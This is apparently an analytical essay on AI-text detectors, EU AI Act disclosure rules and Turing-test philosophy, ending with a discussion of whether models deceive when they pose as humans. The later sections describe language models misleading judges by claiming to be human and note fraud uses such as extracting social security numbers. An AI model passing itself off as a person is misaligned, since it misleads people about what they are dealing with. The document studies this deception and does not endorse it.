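Chance errors at a rate of one in 10,000 would practically never affect three stories out of five. Either Pangram is far less reliable on stories like these than on the collections researchers have used to test it, or something did not show up in the interviews and drafts. The Foundation looked at how the writers worked, while Pangram had only the finished stories, so neither finding directly checks the other. Counting the case as three errors by Pangram or by the Foundation would assume which one is right.

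The dispute over the Caine Prize in the autumn was similar. The prize's investigators concluded from drafts and timestamps that Simbarashe Kundizeza had worked on his story for 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had scored the previous 25 winners as entirely human. This suggests that the detector doesn't routinely flag African literary fiction. But with only 25 stories, its false positive rate on such writing could still be above 10%, so the larger tests are better support for Pangram. The prize will now require publishers and shortlisted writers to make a declaration about AI, Mutsaka reports.

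An investigation can also go against the author. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, removed a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after investigating similar allegations, which he denied.

NPR notes that the writers accused in these scandals were all nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, the chair of the Caine Prize, calls this racism, while NPR adds that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Both could be right, because even if a detector has the same error rate for every group, its false accusations will fall mainly on whichever group people check most.

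### How the EU's AI Act uses both standards

European law bases one duty, the disclosure of deepfakes, on human perception and another on machine detection. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (quoted in Zolynski, 2026, *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*). Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains that anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose it in a way that people can understand without a detection tool.

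According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the official guidelines apply this test to the audience the maker could reasonably foresee, and they cover subjects that could plausibly exist. The synthetic faces that misled students would therefore probably qualify as deepfakes, even though a classifier detected them.

Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a form that software can read. This applies whether or not the result would mislead anyone, so even a cartoon needs a mark. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that providers must also make a means of detecting the mark available. The guidelines exempt source code, where watermarks tend to be weak anyway. Correcting grammar or translating a text doesn't require a mark, but a paraphrase that changes its style does,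 even if all the ideas came from a person.

Chatbots must also tell people they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt, because people find it increasingly hard to recognize a machine.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), so that duty now covers older systems too. The extension never applied to deepfake labels (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The amending law that granted the extension also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but it left the content of the transparency duties unchanged (Goodwin, *Not Delayed,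 Not Deferred*, 2026).

In June, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that its own methods are equally adequate, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

The definition of a deepfake doesn't include text. People who publish machine-written text have to label it only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest and no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. An author who sells a machine-written novel would therefore not normally have to tell readers, however convincing it is, although the company whose model generated it is required to mark the text.

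## What each verdict says about capability and deception

Whether a person or a program is the right judge depends on what one wants to know, as with the two duties in the EU's AI Act. People treat the verdict "human" as evidence for at least four claims about an AI system: that it can do a task (capability), that it reproduces human behaviour faithfully (fidelity), that it does mislead people (effect), and that it tends to mislead them (disposition).

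A system can meet one of these descriptions without the others. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic but doesn't imitate anyone. An answering machine misleads callers who mistake it for a live person, although it can't hold a conversation and nobody built it to mislead.

### Turing's case for the test

Turing was interested in capability. He argued that an interrogator can bring up almost any subject by asking questions, while typed messages hide irrelevant things such as looks. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Someone who had only memorised a poem would soon run out of answers about it. In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan, and that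 "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this for other people either. We normally assume that they think, and he saw no reason to demand more of a machine that could answer as his witness did. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail the game. He called this objection "a very strong one", but it does not affect a machine that passes.

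In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes Turing saying on BBC radio in 1952 that he didn't want to give a definition of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats a pass as probabilistic evidence, which becomes stronger with longer games, more games, and more skilful interrogators. The evidence also depends on the questions. Jones and Bergen's judges seldom asked about knowledge or reasoning, so most didn't give the machine anything like Turing's oral examination.

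### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that no conversation can prove that a machine is intelligent, meaning that it has thought or reason. He noted that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk alone with ELIZA, a program he had written. To give the test by conversation its best chance, Block replaced the judge with a stricter standard, the ability to reply sensibly to anything someone might type.

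He then described a machine that would meet this standard. A team of programmers goes through every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and stores only those in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. It always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

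Block supported this with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly without understanding the game. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He claimed only that some ways of producing replies, such as looking them up, rule intelligence out. He didn't require the system to work like a human brain, and thought that Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent.

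One reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block himself estimated that an hour's test would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The encyclopedia cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman made a similar point in the 1952 broadcast, saying that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years". In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, Shieber (2014) calculates the longest test a memorising machine could pass, given physical limits on storage.

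Block answered that the table only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But its size matters a great deal to someone who treats a pass as evidence, because no real machine that passes a long test could be using a complete table. Shieber (2006) similarly argues that the test is good enough if we accept statistical proof in place of logical proof and make weak assumptions about which machines could exist.

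Block also thought a smaller machine might be enough. People get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a limited table with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the argument needs a complete table and can't rely on tricks that nobody has specified. Other defenders of the test would add a rule that the machine must avoid an impossibly large search. Block replied that this rule concerns the machine's inner workings, which he had said we have to consider. A few philosophers say the lookup machine would have some intelligence because it processes information.

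Block's argument defeats the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to pass, but it weakens a pass as evidence of intelligence much less. Llama 3.1 405B, which judges picked over real people about half the time, consists of about 405 billion numbers. That is far too few to store a reply to every possible conversation, so it must produce most of its replies by some means other than looking them up. Block's chess player is still a useful warning, because the more a performance repeats other people's thinking, the less we can learn from it about the performer. A language model's good answer on a subject people have often written about is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a good answer to a question nobody has asked before.

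### French's questions

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed that anything able to pass the Turing test must be intelligent, but objected that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft and bats all fail. The test identifies only things that fly like the island's seagulls, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to understand flight.

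French thought that a good interrogator could always expose a machine by asking about associations that people pick up from experience. Examples include how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a teddy bear or a film star, and how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. People answer easily but can't say exactly why, because the answers depend on unconscious links between ideas. The interrogator first puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people, then picks as human the witness whose answers are closer to the group's average. This procedure resembles a detector more than an ordinary conversation, since it compares each witness with a measured sample of human behaviour.

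Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a simple program that had no human experience. It searched about 350 million web pages and counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". It rated Flugly 1 out of 10 as a name for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order as French's. But three ratings would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and the actress's score rested on a single page. The method also automatically gave the lowest item a 1 and the highest a 10. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, found that the program failed on other simple questions because it couldn't account for context or how the ideas were related.

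Modern language models take account of context, so this criticism of Turney's program doesn't necessarily apply to them. GPT-4.5 passed with ordinary judges without having lived a human life, but those judges hadn't polled anyone beforehand, as French's test requires. The detector GPTZero could identify most of the same machine witnesses, which supports French's broader view that a well-prepared judge can find differences that casual questioning misses. It doesn't support his explanation, because GPTZero learned from samples of writing and the differences it found may have nothing to do with experiences such as falling off bicycles or tasting strawberries.

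The encyclopedia entry raises other doubts. People may not agree about such ratings as much as French assumed. One of the entry's authors, for example, thinks Flugly would be a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like a rude word from his student days. French also proposed measuring how quickly witnesses recognise related words, but typed messages could easily hide reaction times. Turing never said that a machine must pass to count as intelligent, so the seagull story doesn't refute him, though it does show why failing is such poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French later repeated that the test is too hard and too focused on humans to measure machine intelligence in general.

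### Humanlikeness and ability

Ben Bergen reached a related conclusion after running the test with machines that passed. He told UC San Diego that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so intelligence is no longer the issue and the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The machines won partly by making mistakes as a person would, and a very capable machine may even have to hide some of its ability in order to pass. The persona instructions support Bergen's view, since they doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it better at mathematics or science.

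Passing is still an achievement, because a machine that keeps up a believable conversation with a suspicious stranger has to follow what the stranger says, answer in a suitable tone and avoid contradicting itself. A pass is good evidence of those abilities over the length of the test, but much weaker evidence of abilities that no judge tested.

Being recognisable as a machine doesn't show that a system lacks ability either. A simple formula could tell apart nearly all of the human and machine answers in Zhao and colleagues' study, although every answer was correct. The detector Binoculars has also accepted machine text as human when it was largely nonsense, so passing a detector doesn't show ability. To find out whether a system can do a task, one has to mark its work on that task.

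### Faithful imitation

Social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to simulate arguments on social media. Many check that the models behave as people do by asking readers whether the output sounds human. Pagan and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass, because readers overlook differences in wording and emotion. In a study of how hostility spreads through a network, for instance, readers could find every simulated reply believable even though the replies are too polite overall, and the simulation would give the wrong answer.

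The differences Pagan and colleagues found, including the one in rudeness, are of this kind. The researchers also used a program that counts words in 194 categories, such as affection or politics. On Reddit, all nine models differed significantly from people in at least 12 of the 20 categories where differences were most common.

Misleading a detector isn't enough to show fidelity either. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for their classifier to recognise, but they were also among those that differed from people in the most categories. A classifier combines many features into one verdict, and a model can improve on some of those features while remaining wrong on the ones a researcher cares about.

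A detector may respond to differences that don't matter. On X, hashtag and emoji counts were among the most useful clues. A simulation that used too few emojis could still be a good guide to which arguments people make, though not to how they express them. The leftover line breaks that some detectors relied on have nothing to do with how anyone writes. Statistical significance can also exaggerate small differences, because larger samples make smaller differences significant. Pagan and colleagues found the fewest differing categories on Bluesky and the most on Reddit, but they had about 1,200 human replies from Bluesky, 5,000 from X and 9,800 from Reddit.

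A detector is therefore more useful here for finding differences than as a pass-or-fail test. The researcher can look at which features distinguished the machine's text and decide whether they would change the result of the simulation. Even a perfect match would show only that the model writes like these users in the situations sampled, whereas people usually run simulations to learn what would happen in a new situation.

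### Who is misled

Whether a fake misleads people depends on what they believe when they encounter it. Someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice doesn't run a detector, so its accuracy doesn't help them. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners mistook about 39% of the clones for real voices. That figure is a better guide to the danger for an unsuspecting person on the phone than any detector's error rate, but it may well be too low, because the listeners knew that some of the voices were artificial.

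Detectors can protect people who never use them if a telephone company or social media platform uses them to check material before delivering it. The protection depends on how much material the company checks and what it does with the results. If a platform ran a detector with a true positive rate of 97% on a tenth of its material and blocked everything the detector flagged, it would stop less than 10% of the fakes.

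A judge can answer wrongly without having been misled by the machine. Being misled means believing something false, and a judge who guesses at random has no belief either way. An accuracy of 50% could come from judges who are all unsure, or from confident judges, half of whom are wrong. Confidence ratings help to separate these cases. The novices who judged American news articles were confident despite their poor results, so many of them probably held false beliefs about who had written the articles.

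When the only question is who or what produced a text, neither a human judge nor a detector checks whether the text is accurate. A reader who mistakes an accurate machine-made report for a journalist's work still gets the news right. An openly labelled chatbot can give false medical advice to someone who knows it is a machine.

### Whether deception requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether causing a false belief is enough to count as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* begins with a dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", and points out that it would apply to a white object that looks red under coloured light. It would also apply to honest misunderstandings, such as when Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul believes the talk is about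 C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident. Many others reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and use "mislead" for both intentional and accidental cases.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxes the last condition. On his version, someone who persuades a friend that a bridge is safe, without having any opinion about the bridge, has deceived the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A machine therefore wouldn't need to believe that its statement was false to count as deceptive, but it would still need an intention.

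Deception doesn't require a lie or even a statement. A person can deceive others by wearing a police uniform or by saying something true that suggests something false. A machine that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes could seem human without ever claiming to be. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the misleading signals came from the researchers, who delayed the machines' replies. On the traditional definition, the clearest claim is that the researchers used a machine to deceive judges who had agreed to take part. We can't tell from the judges' verdicts whether the machine also had intentions of its own.

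### A game about lying

Cameron Jones draws a more worrying conclusion from the results. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," he told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be very good at it. Turing would have accepted that the game is about lying. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, required a "considerable proportion" of its members to "be taken in by the pretence", and said the machine could use "all sorts of tricks".

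It is debatable whether a machine that says "I'm human" in this game is lying. Carson thinks a statement is a lie only if the speaker guarantees its truth. In his example, two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their highest price, and expect each other to do so, aren't lying because neither guarantees anything. The judge in a three-party test may be in the same position, since the judge knows that one witness is a machine playing to win. Other philosophers define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, which a player could do even when everyone knows the rules. Under either definition, a judge who picks the machine as the human may come away with a false belief, and a fraudster could use the same skill on someone who never agreed to play.

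The result shows that the machine can mislead, but it shows less about what the machine tends to do. Block distinguishes a capacity from a disposition. An intelligent system may be able to act intelligently and yet not do so, for instance because it believes that this isn't in its interest. Similarly, a model may be able to pose as a person but never do so unless instructed. Jones and Bergen instructed every modern model in their games to pose as a person, whether or not they also gave it a persona.

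The comparison with actors isn't entirely reassuring. A model that poses as a person whenever a user tells it to is at least disposed to obey such instructions, and it makes no difference to the person it misleads who had the idea. Bergen points out that many people would like to use bots to win votes, sell products or get social security numbers. A model's ability under instruction may be the right thing to measure when assessing how much harm it could do if anyone can instruct it.

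A poor result is ambiguous too. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. However intelligent it was, it would fail as soon as someone asked "Are you a machine?" GPT-3.5 sometimes admitted that it was an AI. Researchers who want to measure ability treat such answers as a nuisance. The test of spoken conversation excluded recordings in which a system identified itself as an AI. This was sensible for measuring ability, but it discarded some of the best evidence about whether a system is disposed to deceive.

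To measure disposition, researchers would have to leave out the instruction to pose as a person. They could have people sincerely ask a model whether it is human, vary the incentive for a false answer, and count how often it gives one. A detector wouldn't help them tell whether an answer is true, because it only estimates whether a machine wrote it, which the researchers already know.

### The four combinations

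The table covers judges and detectors given the same kind of material. "Fooled" means they identify its source little better than chance. Each row includes an example from the experiments.

| Result | Can it do the task? | Does it imitate people faithfully? | Does it mislead people? | Is it disposed to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fooled, detector fooled (two advanced speech synthesisers in the 2021 listening game) | It can produce convincing output of this kind. Its other abilities remain untested. | Possibly, but a better detector or more material might still show differences. | It can mislead people like these judges about the source, if they form a definite belief. More skilled people might not be fooled. | This doesn't follow. A synthesiser reads out whatever its user supplies. |
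| People fooled, detector not fooled (GPT-4.5 with a persona, judged by people and by GPTZero) | It can hold a convincing short conversation. The detector's success doesn't count against this. | Not completely. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. | It can, unless someone runs the detector and acts on the result. | This doesn't follow, because the researchers told it to pose as a person. |
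| People not fooled, detector fooled (ELIZA, judged by people and by GPTZero) | The verdicts don't settle this. A capable system can be easy to recognise, and a detector can accept nonsense. | No. People noticed a difference that the detector missed. | Seldom, when people are looking for a machine. It may mislead people who aren't. | The result doesn't rule this out. A system could often make false claims that nobody believes. |
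| People not fooled, detector not fooled (GPT-4o's news articles, judged by expert readers and by Pangram) | The verdicts don't settle this. Correct answers can be easy to recognise as a machine's. | Not completely, though the differences may be harmless for some purposes. | Seldom, for people as skilled as these. The same articles fooled novices. | The result doesn't rule this out. Readers may recognise a machine's text and still believe false statements in it. |
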